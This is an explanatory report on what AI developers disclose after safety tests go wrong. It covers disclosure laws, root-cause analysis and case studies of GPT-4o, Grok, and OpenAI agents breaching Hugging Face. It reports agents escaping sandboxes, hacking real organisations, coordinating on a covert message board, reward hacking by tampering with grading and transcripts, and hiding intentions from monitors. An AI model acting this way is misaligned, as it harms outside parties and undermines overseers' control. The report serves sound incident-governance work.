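# What AI Developers Must Disclose After a Safety Test Goes Wrong: Causes, Fixes and the Law

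## Background: who tests AI models, who regulates them, and what went wrong in 2026

Before an AI company releases a new model, it tests what the model can do and how it behaves. Most of these tests end in a score, but in a few, the model does something the developer had forbidden or had not foreseen, such as breaking into a real company's computers. The developer must then decide what to disclose and to whom. It can describe what happened, explain why, or report only what it has repaired since. Laws in the European Union and several American states now govern parts of that decision. The oldest of these duties dates from August 2025, and the newest take effect in January 2027.

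In May 2026 Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that tests other firms' models, gave Google's Gemini a hacking exercise against a fictional company. The fictional name happened to match a real internet domain, and some of the test environments were unintentionally connected to the internet. Gemini guessed its way into one real company's system and entered two more with login details it found in public repositories. Google confirmed this on 18 September, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google said it had made sure the three companies knew and had worked with its testing partner to adjust the procedure. Irregular said it had fixed the known issues and added safeguards.

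A regulator, or one of the three companies, could also reasonably ask how the connection came to be open, why the labs heard of the problem only in late July, and whether another tester might make the same mistake. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's position that it did not need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. Whether the law required an announcement depends on the jurisdiction, who suffered harm and what counts as an incident.

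### Models, agents and sandboxes

This report concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. American state law defines them by the computing power used in training. New York's threshold is more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has extra duties. European law has its own category for the most capable models, the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk.

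A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and lets it work through a task step by step, choosing each action based on the result of the last. An agent that gets stuck can try another approach. This is useful in ordinary work, but in a test the new approach may take the agent outside the limits the tester intended.

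A safety evaluation is a set of tasks that measures a dangerous ability or a bad tendency. OpenAI was running one called ExploitGym when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks requires an agent to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and bring back an answer, the "flag", as proof. Some of the tasks may have no known solution. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before that month, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

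Agents take such tests inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that carries out the agent's actions and limits their effect on anything outside. The isolation is seldom total. An agent that writes software has to install packages, so OpenAI let its sandboxes connect to an internal package store called Artifactory, which could download packages from the internet. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI identified flaws in Artifactory as the agents' main way out.

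A sandbox escape is a breakout through a flaw in the containment. The Gemini case was different because the connection was already open. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, the institute had deliberately switched on internet access, and the agents then took actions it had not sanctioned. ComplexDiscovery warns against conflating these problems. The distinction matters when looking for causes, because an escape raises questions about the strength of the containment, an open connection raises questions about who configured the test, and unsanctioned behaviour on a permitted connection raises questions about the model.

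Developers often run such evaluations with some of the usual protections off. A released model normally sits behind classifiers, separate programs that detect and block requests or answers that look like misuse. If the classifiers stay on during a hacking test, a low score may only show that they work, and the developer learns little about what the model could do for someone who got round them. OpenAI therefore ran ExploitGym without them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did the same in its cybersecurity evaluations, though its models kept their safety training, which is part of the model itself. (It sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions without that training.)

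The practice is risky because it places the fewest barriers on the model most likely to attempt an attack. OpenAI argues that the guardrails in its products would have detected the July activity as unsafe. That matters to customers deciding whether to trust the products, but it is less reassuring to a company whose servers the test reached.

### Who tests, and who hears about it

Developers do much of the testing themselves. They also hire firms such as Irregular and give government institutes access, mostly voluntarily. In September, Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI before release. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes the decision as a first for a major model and an illustration of the limits of Britain's voluntary approach. A developer may also learn from an outside tester how its own model behaved. OpenAI, for example, heard from Irregular on 29 July that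 its models had reached the public internet during a test.

Once the developer knows about the failure, it might inform three audiences. The party whose systems the model entered needs details quickly, such as which passwords to change and what the model copied. A regulator needs to judge whether the failure will recur, at the same company or elsewhere. Aviation, healthcare and heavy industry have long had formal systems for reporting accidents and near misses for this purpose, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses them as a template. The public has no power to order changes, but customers, investors and voters can use the information to make their own decisions.

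A developer may report an incident to one audience but not to another. Google told the three companies, and a spokesperson said that it had notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. The public found out because *The Wall Street Journal* asked. OpenAI was much quicker after the Hugging Face breach. It informed Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it made the connection, and the public the next day. It also reported the breach to the European regulator, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). But when OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. It has since apologised.

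How a developer classifies an incident can determine who hears about it. OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German wiki, but the company did not announce this the way it had announced the Hugging Face breach. It later said it had treated the breach as a security incident, for which it had an established procedure, and the wiki hijacking as misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) of a kind it had already described publicly. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes this explanation and the company's admission that its disclosure practices for misalignment need to expand. The European Commission had received a report about the wiki but would not say when it arrived, according to Fortune (2026).

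The law can also keep incident reports secret. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that New York will exempt the incident reports it receives from its public-records law. A developer could explain a failure fully to the state and publish only a sentence about the fix.

### The rules and their dates

In the European Union, the central provision is Article 55 of the AI Act. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). On 10 July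 2025, the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can use to show that they comply. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

The AI Office issued its first formal requests for information under the Act on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's breaches. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as the first test of enforcement. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office has opened an investigation, but a Commission spokesperson quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings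 in December 2026 or January 2027.

The United States has state laws but no federal equivalent. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The act sets the usual limit at 72 hours from 1 January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, with a 72-hour limit. It also requires independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*.

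All three states use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident, and Fischer and Presta think no AI breakout so far has clearly met it. California may go further. On 18 November it published recommendations for new legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

Merken and Scarcella (2026) conclude in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear federal obligation to disclose it publicly, unless the event also involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under a particular industry's reporting rule. Several bills in Congress would require incident reports, but none had become law by late November. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which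 six large technology companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary and contains commitments on internal controls and audits.

### The incidents of 2026

The list is ordered by the date of each event, or by the date of disclosure if neither the developer nor the press has given the event's date. It includes findings that harmed nobody, because the duty to report those is the least settled.

- May: During training runs at OpenAI, agents in separate sandboxes left one another notes in Artifactory and, by 26 May, used it to reach the internet.
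- May: Gemini entered the systems of three companies during Irregular's test. Google confirmed it on 18 September.
- June: An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it on 23 September.
- 26 June to 5 July: Agents in an OpenAI evaluation took administrator control of Artifactory and caused an outage. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.
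- 8 to 13 July: OpenAI's agents regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.
- 23 to 30 July: Anthropic searched its test transcripts and found that Claude models had compromised three organisations. It notified them on 27 July and published an account on 30 July, from which Willison (2026) quotes: the prompts had told the models that they had no internet access.
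- By 7 August: Meta's name had joined those of OpenAI and Anthropic on the list of developers whose models compromised outside organisations in Irregular's tests, as Semafor reported.
- August: AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions in its own test, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Early September: The hijacking of the German wiki became public. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report.
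- September: Anthropic disclosed a fourth breach. In one of the four cases Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.
- 20 September: An automated kill switch failed, and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand, Fladgate report.
- Late September: OpenAI disclosed further incidents, this time involving US federal agencies.
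- 28 September: OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had proved adept at lying to users in internal tests.
- 18 November: OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them.

There is no agreed count of AI agent incidents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions (*Documented AI Agent Incidents*). Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted an average of 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August. The figures differ mostly because the two organisations define incidents differently.

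The best available figures on what developers disclose come from Manifold Security, an AI agent security company. It examined 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 and found that the median disclosure came 70 days after the agent's first action. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause. That percentage is rough because the sample excludes incidents that companies kept private, and Manifold used its own judgement to decide what counted as a full account. Developers may also leave a cause unexplained because they are unsure of it, not because they are concealing it. OpenAI wrote of the email scripts that the behaviour might stem from training meant to make its models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, but said it was uncertain.

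## What a root cause is, and what an account of the fix leaves out

There is no agreed standard for what counts as a full account of a root cause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several frameworks for reporting AI incidents and finds that they differ substantially in how they treat causes. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, asks in its framework whether the AI system was a direct cause of the harm or a contributing factor. Other frameworks initially call for little more than a likely cause. Developers can therefore mean quite different things when they say they have found out what went wrong.

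### Four terms and one invented case

Suppose a developer tests an agent's hacking skills in a sandbox. Months earlier, an engineer opened a network route to install some software and never closed it. The agent fails to solve its task in the intended way, so it uses the route to reach the internet and finds the answer on a public website. Monitoring software had flagged similar attempts the previous week, but nobody acted on the alerts. During training, the developer had rewarded the agent for passing tests by any means.

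The immediate cause is the last event before the failure. Here, the agent connected to the internet through the open route. The immediate cause is usually the easiest to establish because network logs record it.

A contributing factor makes a failure more likely or more severe but is not enough to cause it. The ignored alerts are an example. An engineer who had acted on them might have stopped the test in time, but ignoring them could not by itself have put the agent on the internet.

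A root cause is a condition without which the failure would not have happened and whose removal would prevent its recurrence. If the engineer had closed the open route, the agent would have stayed inside that day, but it would probably have kept looking for other ways out, so the route meets only the first half of that definition. The failure has two root causes, the training reward and the lack of any rule that someone must check the network before a test. The missing rule explains why the route stayed open for months. Removing each cause would prevent a different kind of recurrence. Better training would not stop an agent that reached a real system by mistake, as Gemini did in Irregular's test, and a network check would not stop one that found an unknown flaw.

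A corrective measure is any change the developer makes in response to the incident. Closing the route addresses the immediate cause, assigning someone to read the alerts addresses the contributing factor, and changing the rewards or requiring a network check addresses a root cause. Readers therefore learn little about causes from a list of corrective measures unless the developer says which cause each one addresses.

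The developer in this case could truthfully write that it had closed the route, rebuilt the sandbox and added monitoring. That would be a remediation narrative, which describes the repairs without establishing why the failure happened. It would reassure people worried about that route, but another developer could not tell from it whether its own agents were likely to do the same.

*AIR* (2026) makes a similar distinction in evaluating a system that detects and responds to unsafe actions by agents. It counts "remediation" as successful when the system contains the incident and restores a safe environment. It counts "eradication" separately, when the system also produces a rule that prevents the same incident in future runs. Even eradication can leave the root cause in place. A rule that blocked the open route would stop a repeat of the invented incident, but the agent would be just as inclined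 to look for another route.

### How to tell a causal account from a remediation narrative

The simplest way to check a stated root cause is to ask whether the failure would still have happened without it. According to Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI closed the vulnerabilities that had made its agents' shared message board possible before the Hugging Face breach, but a model that was still running rebuilt the board within two days. The vulnerabilities therefore could not have been the whole cause.

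A good explanation should also cover earlier events of the same kind. If the invented agent had tried other routes in three previous tests, the training reward would explain those attempts but the open route would not. Outsiders can seldom check this because the developer holds the records of the earlier tests. A developer that describes a failure as isolated should say whether it has searched those records.

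The same cause can also produce failures elsewhere, so a causal account should predict where the failure will recur. If the training reward caused it, other agents trained with that reward should cheat too, even on work unrelated to hacking. For example, a coding agent might delete a test that its program fails. If the missing network check caused it, the next failure should come in another test set up by the same team, whichever model it uses. Other developers can act on these predictions, but not on a report that someone else has closed a route.

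Finally, the developer should be able to say what evidence would disprove its explanation. The claim about training would be false if an agent trained without the reward took the open route just as often. No experiment could disprove a statement that the model "behaved unexpectedly", because it only restates the failure.

A developer may not know the cause of a failure in the first few days, and Sidhu and colleagues leave open how much causal information an initial report should contain. One existing classification scheme for AI failures marks each cause as "known" or "potential". With labels like these, a developer can publish a hypothesis early without claiming more than it knows.

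The EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, shows that a fix can leave the cause unexplained. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the problem after researchers reported it. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan found that the public advisories described what happened but omitted the sensitive information needed to establish why Copilot complied. It may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These two failures could require different defences. Without Copilot's logs, reasoning and change records, outsiders cannot judge whether the patch was adequate.

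### The objection that accidents have no root cause

Many accident researchers distrust the idea of a root cause. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that when investigators trace a chain of events backwards, their choice of where to stop is largely arbitrary. In her view, accidents come from inadequate control over how the parts of a system interact, and they can happen even when every part works as designed. Sidney Dekker, in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006), says that investigators construct causes rather than find them. Richard Cook, a physician who studied safety in medicine, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that complex systems always contain many small flaws and that a disaster needs several of them at once, so it is wrong to single one out.

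The invented case supports them. If either the open route or the training reward had been absent, the agent would probably have stayed in the sandbox that day. Prompt action on the alerts might also have kept it there. The developer may prefer to blame the engineer who forgot to close the route, since that mistake is easy to fix and casts no doubt on the model. A critic of the company may prefer to blame the training, and both can call their choice the root cause.

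The usual reply is that a report can list several causes, both technical and organisational. Aviation investigators already do this with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. In the invented case, the agent's connection would be the unsafe act and the open route a precondition. The unread alerts would fall under unsafe supervision, and the decision to reward any passing result would be an organisational influence.

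This answers Cook better than it answers Dekker, because someone still has to decide how far back to go. A long list can also be evasive. If a developer gives fifteen conditions equal weight, readers learn little about which to worry about. It would help if the developer said, for each condition, whether removing it would have prevented the failure or only made it less likely. A regulator or rival developer could then dispute the choice of causes.

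### When the cause lies in training

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training, so a fault may not trace back to a single line of code, as it often does in an ordinary program. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one stage of this training, reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model a prompt, rates its responses using several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and then updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely. If the model earns a high rating by taking a shortcut, the same process makes shortcuts more likely.

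Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors are the developer's choices, including training data, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors are the circumstances of the particular task, such as vague instructions, excessive access to tools or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Here the term describes visible flaws in behaviour and does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

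Cognitive errors are the most immediate causes of an incident, but they arise from the other two groups. In the invented case, the agent made a bad decision that the open route made possible and the training reward made attractive. An explanation that covered only the decision would leave out the route and the reward, which are the parts the developer could change.

Whether a behaviour came from the system prompt or from training also matters for repairs. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes and see the behaviour stop in its product. But if the tendency came from training, it may reappear when the model runs under a different prompt.

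### What evidence can establish

Transcripts are the obvious place to start. A complete log records the timestamped inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, and can show an agent reading a malicious instruction and then changing course. But the order of events is not always enough to explain them, and a transcript contains no direct evidence about training. It may also no longer exist. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* reports, for example, that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Under agreements with some approved customers, it kept nothing. When many agents work together, their memory systems may not preserve enough for investigators to trace which agent did what.

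Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. During one evaluation of an OpenAI agent, the chain of thought contained a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. However, the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the intention and cheat anyway. Küsters cites other research in which disclosure rates were mostly below 20%. Innocent-looking reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a model had no plan to break the rules, though an explicit plan is fairly strong evidence that it did.

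An experiment can go further. The investigator runs the same task many times with and without one change and counts how often the failure occurs. If the change removes something, the experiment is called an ablation. The experiment requires the exact version of the model, the same settings and tools, and enough runs to rule out luck. Suppose the invented agent takes the open route in one run out of 100. If the developer changes the prompt and sees no escapes in the next 100 runs, the result means little, because there was a 37% chance of seeing none even if the change did nothing (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The developer would need about 300 runs without an escape to bring that chance below 5%.

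Changing one condition at a time can still miss a cause that works only in combination with another. It can also reveal the trigger without explaining why the model was so easily triggered. If removing a sentence from the prompt stops the behaviour, that sentence helped cause it, but the model's training may have as well.

To investigate the role of training, the developer can review which behavior was rewarded. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends keeping a change log for every new model version, covering the training data, feedback and learning methods. In the invented case, the developer could search its training runs for agents that used a forbidden route and still received full marks. If it found many, the training explanation would be plausible. To prove it, the developer would have to train another model without those rewards and compare the two, which is expensive for a frontier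 model. A smaller model would be cheaper to train but might not respond in the same way.

To explain why nobody acted on the alerts, investigators also need records of who approved the test, what risks they had considered and how staff were supposed to escalate a warning. Sidhu and colleagues call this the organisational context and recommend that monitoring preserve it alongside the technical data.

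Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan would have developers put only part of this material in an incident report: the exact model version, its non-sensitive settings, a description of the tools and a redacted log. The developer would keep the complete logs, training documents and details of each tool's state, and give them to investigators on request. Serious cases might justify access to the model itself, perhaps on the developer's premises, so that investigators could reconstruct the incident. This division seems sensible, but it depends on the developer keeping the evidence before anyone knows there will be an investigation.

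### GPT-4o: two explanations in four days

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), on 29 April. Most of it concerned the rollback and planned improvements, such as better training techniques, more guardrails and more testing by users. OpenAI attributed the problem to having "focused too much on short-term feedback", but did not explain how that feedback had changed the model or why its tests had missed the result. The programmer Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin".

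OpenAI's second post, on 2 May, was much better. It explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

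OpenAI also described its own mistakes. The tests it required before release did not include one for sycophancy, although its published principles for model behaviour discouraged it. Results from the existing tests and from a trial with a small number of users looked good, but some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this "the wrong call".

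This account gives both technical and organisational causes. If it is right, sycophancy could return whenever OpenAI gives user approval more weight, and other behavioural problems could go undetected if no test measures them. OpenAI could test the account by training the model without the new reward signal and seeing whether the flattery disappears, but the post reports no such experiment. Restoring the old version showed that the cause lay somewhere in the update but could not show which change was responsible, and OpenAI presented its explanation as an "early assessment". Willison compared the post to a good outage postmortem, the report software engineers write after a service fails.

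### Grok: an unauthorised change and some outdated instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to explain its chatbot Grok twice in the same year. In May 2025 Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X. xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The person had circumvented xAI's review process. The company promised to publish its prompts, add checks on changes and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

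The statement identified an immediate cause and a failed control, but left out who made the change, what the new instruction was and how the person got past the review. In February, Grok had briefly censored sources that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved change to the prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Two such incidents in three months suggest that xAI's weak control over its prompts was a more important cause than any one employee's actions, which makes the statement look incomplete.

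On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Musk said the next day that it had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. A few days later, xAI said in a longer account that the root cause was an update to code upstream of the Grok bot on X, which had added outdated instructions to the prompt. xAI disabled the bot about 16 hours after the update.

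The company had also run experiments to find which instructions were responsible, and Willison (2025) quotes the three it identified. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce hateful views already in a thread. xAI deleted the added instructions and said it had then simulated the posts that triggered the worst replies to confirm the fix.

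xAI's explanation of the trigger is stronger than anything OpenAI published about GPT-4o, because xAI had tested the effect of individual instructions. Its weak point is the claim, quoted in The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*, that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model". The code update was separate from the model, but the model's training may still have played a part. Members of Congress had already asked Musk why people should not conclude that the outputs reflected patterns in Grok's training data and weights, according to Jewish Insider's *Lawmakers demand answers from Musk over antisemitic Grok AI screeds* (2025). In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, similarly noted that language models initially learn from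 unfiltered online text.

Both explanations could be right, because the instructions may have triggered behaviour that the training had made possible. xAI could have investigated this by giving the same three instructions to other models. If those models had produced similar posts, the instructions would look like the main cause, but if only Grok had, its training would look more important. xAI mentions no such comparison in its published account. In August its head of legal affairs told lawmakers that the episode was "a bug, plain and simple", Jewish Insider reported.

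A related problem appeared within days in Grok 4, xAI's newer model. When asked for its surname, it searched the web and found a meme about an earlier incident in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said. xAI said it had "tweaked the prompts" in response (quoted in Willison, 2025). The outdated code could not explain this reliance on web searches and Musk's views, so removing that code could not prevent every recurrence. In March 2026, X was investigating Grok again over racist and offensive posts, according to the machine-written summary in OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). The summary gives no cause, so it is unclear whether this was the July problem returning or a new one.

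## One incident, several accounts: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Almost everything known about Grok's failures came from xAI, but there are several accounts of the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. They come from OpenAI, which ran the test; Hugging Face; two outside research groups working together; and a critic at a German think tank. The accounts largely agree about what the agents did but differ over why, and some fixes make sense only under one of the explanations. Words such as "wanted" and "believed" describe what the agents wrote in their chains of thought, which is useful but imperfect evidence.

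### From a missing file to a breach

OpenAI published the fullest chronology in its technical report of 26 August. The trouble began on 8 May, during a training run, when an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent's sandbox had no internet access. The agent tried and failed to get out through Artifactory, the internal package store, but left a file there. On 12 May another agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes the next day and added their own, until Artifactory worked as a message board. None of this required hacking, because OpenAI had given the agents a shared login. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, helped by tips from the board. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed some of the board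 activity and the forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym hacking test gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual scanning of the internal network. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network, but advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. Staff investigating the crash found the break-in, took the system offline, withdrew the shared login and blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights. They then rebuilt Artifactory, which erased the message board. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

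By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet, and that afternoon they had a new message board. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them for the others. On 11 July, agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal their own credentials, and later that day they ran commands on those servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters. They copied private data and source code before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

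Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about Artifactory led OpenAI's security staff to the agents. They found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files, asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and learned that it had already cancelled some while responding to the break-in. Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Two of its staff gave a fuller account on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference, and the long reports followed on 26 August.

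### What the two companies explained in July

Hugging Face had to explain an attack without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traced the break-in to two flaws in how the company's servers processed uploaded datasets. The company closed both flaws, which it called "the root vulnerability". The flaws explain why the attack worked, but not why anyone launched it.

Hugging Face's evidence was a log of the attackers' actions. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Of these, 7,677 took place on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. A log like this is good evidence of what the agents did, but Hugging Face could not learn from it how OpenAI had trained them.

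Hugging Face also corrected its account in public. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that it revised its statements about the attack's length and the datasets, and clarified on 30 July that ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part. The attack ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face's listed fixes included better alerts that would reach staff within minutes "any day of the week". It did not say whether slow weekend alerts, a possible contributing factor, had given the agents extra time.

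In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions and described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". It attributed the escape to a previously unknown flaw in the package software and mentioned that it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests. Its response included tighter controls, a joint investigation, help for Hugging Face's defenders and stronger protections in future tests.

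This gave readers an immediate cause and a list of repairs, but OpenAI did not explain why its models went to such lengths, or how they attacked another company for three days without anyone at OpenAI stopping them. It had known about its role for only a day, though, and labelled the findings preliminary. Others in the industry soon asked for more. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way, and that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) was still waiting on 28 July for details of how the agents had left their sandbox.

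### An early objection: the motive is only part of the cause

The July statements fitted reward hacking, a familiar pattern in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as its developer intended. Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy (cep) at first read the incident that way too. After the Black Hat talk, he argued that reward hacking still described the motive but not the joint effort that had developed, in which agents from separate test runs shared methods of attack through a board that came back after OpenAI removed it. He concluded that patching individual flaws was no longer enough, because a system might return to the same behaviour by another route.

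Küsters had only the talk to go on, so he could say little about how training had produced the behaviour. He was also partly wrong to think that OpenAI's monitoring had missed everything until the July outage. Staff had noticed the board in late May, and a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June. OpenAI later disclosed that its chain-of-thought monitors, which scan models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, had not been running on the July tests. These facts strengthen his case that the organisation failed, since people had seen the warnings.

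His doubts about the monitors themselves are harder to dismiss. With millions of transcripts to scan, even an accurate monitor may raise so many false alarms that staff stop responding. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it has published no false-alarm rate, and it had used hindsight to improve the monitoring in its own review. If the current system includes those improvements, it relies on knowledge that was not available in July.

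### Did the agents want the answers?

On 26 August, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, published their own investigation. They had spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working within dates and questions agreed with the company. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They found that around 1,200 agents had used the board and around 700 had joined the attack.

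They also concluded that stealing answers was not the main motive, because the agents already had them. Within an hour of the first message on the main board, an agent suggested that the flags, which are meant to prove that an agent has exploited its target program, could be calculated from published information. Another agent checked this against a real flag, and it worked. Greenblatt (2026) says in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found this universal cheat in less than four hours. The attack on Hugging Face began more than two days later.

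The agents kept going because they thought a correct flag would not be enough. Their instructions told them to use one specified weakness in the program and warned that any other method would fail. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer to check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. Agents that had already seen a calculated flag described themselves as "poisoned", since the scorer might find it in their records. To get round the problem, the agents worked on replacing the target program with an easier one, altering their transcripts, and tampering with the grading. They searched Hugging Face mainly for records of other test runs that might reveal how the scorer worked.

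There was no such scorer. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so any agent could have passed by submitting a calculated flag.

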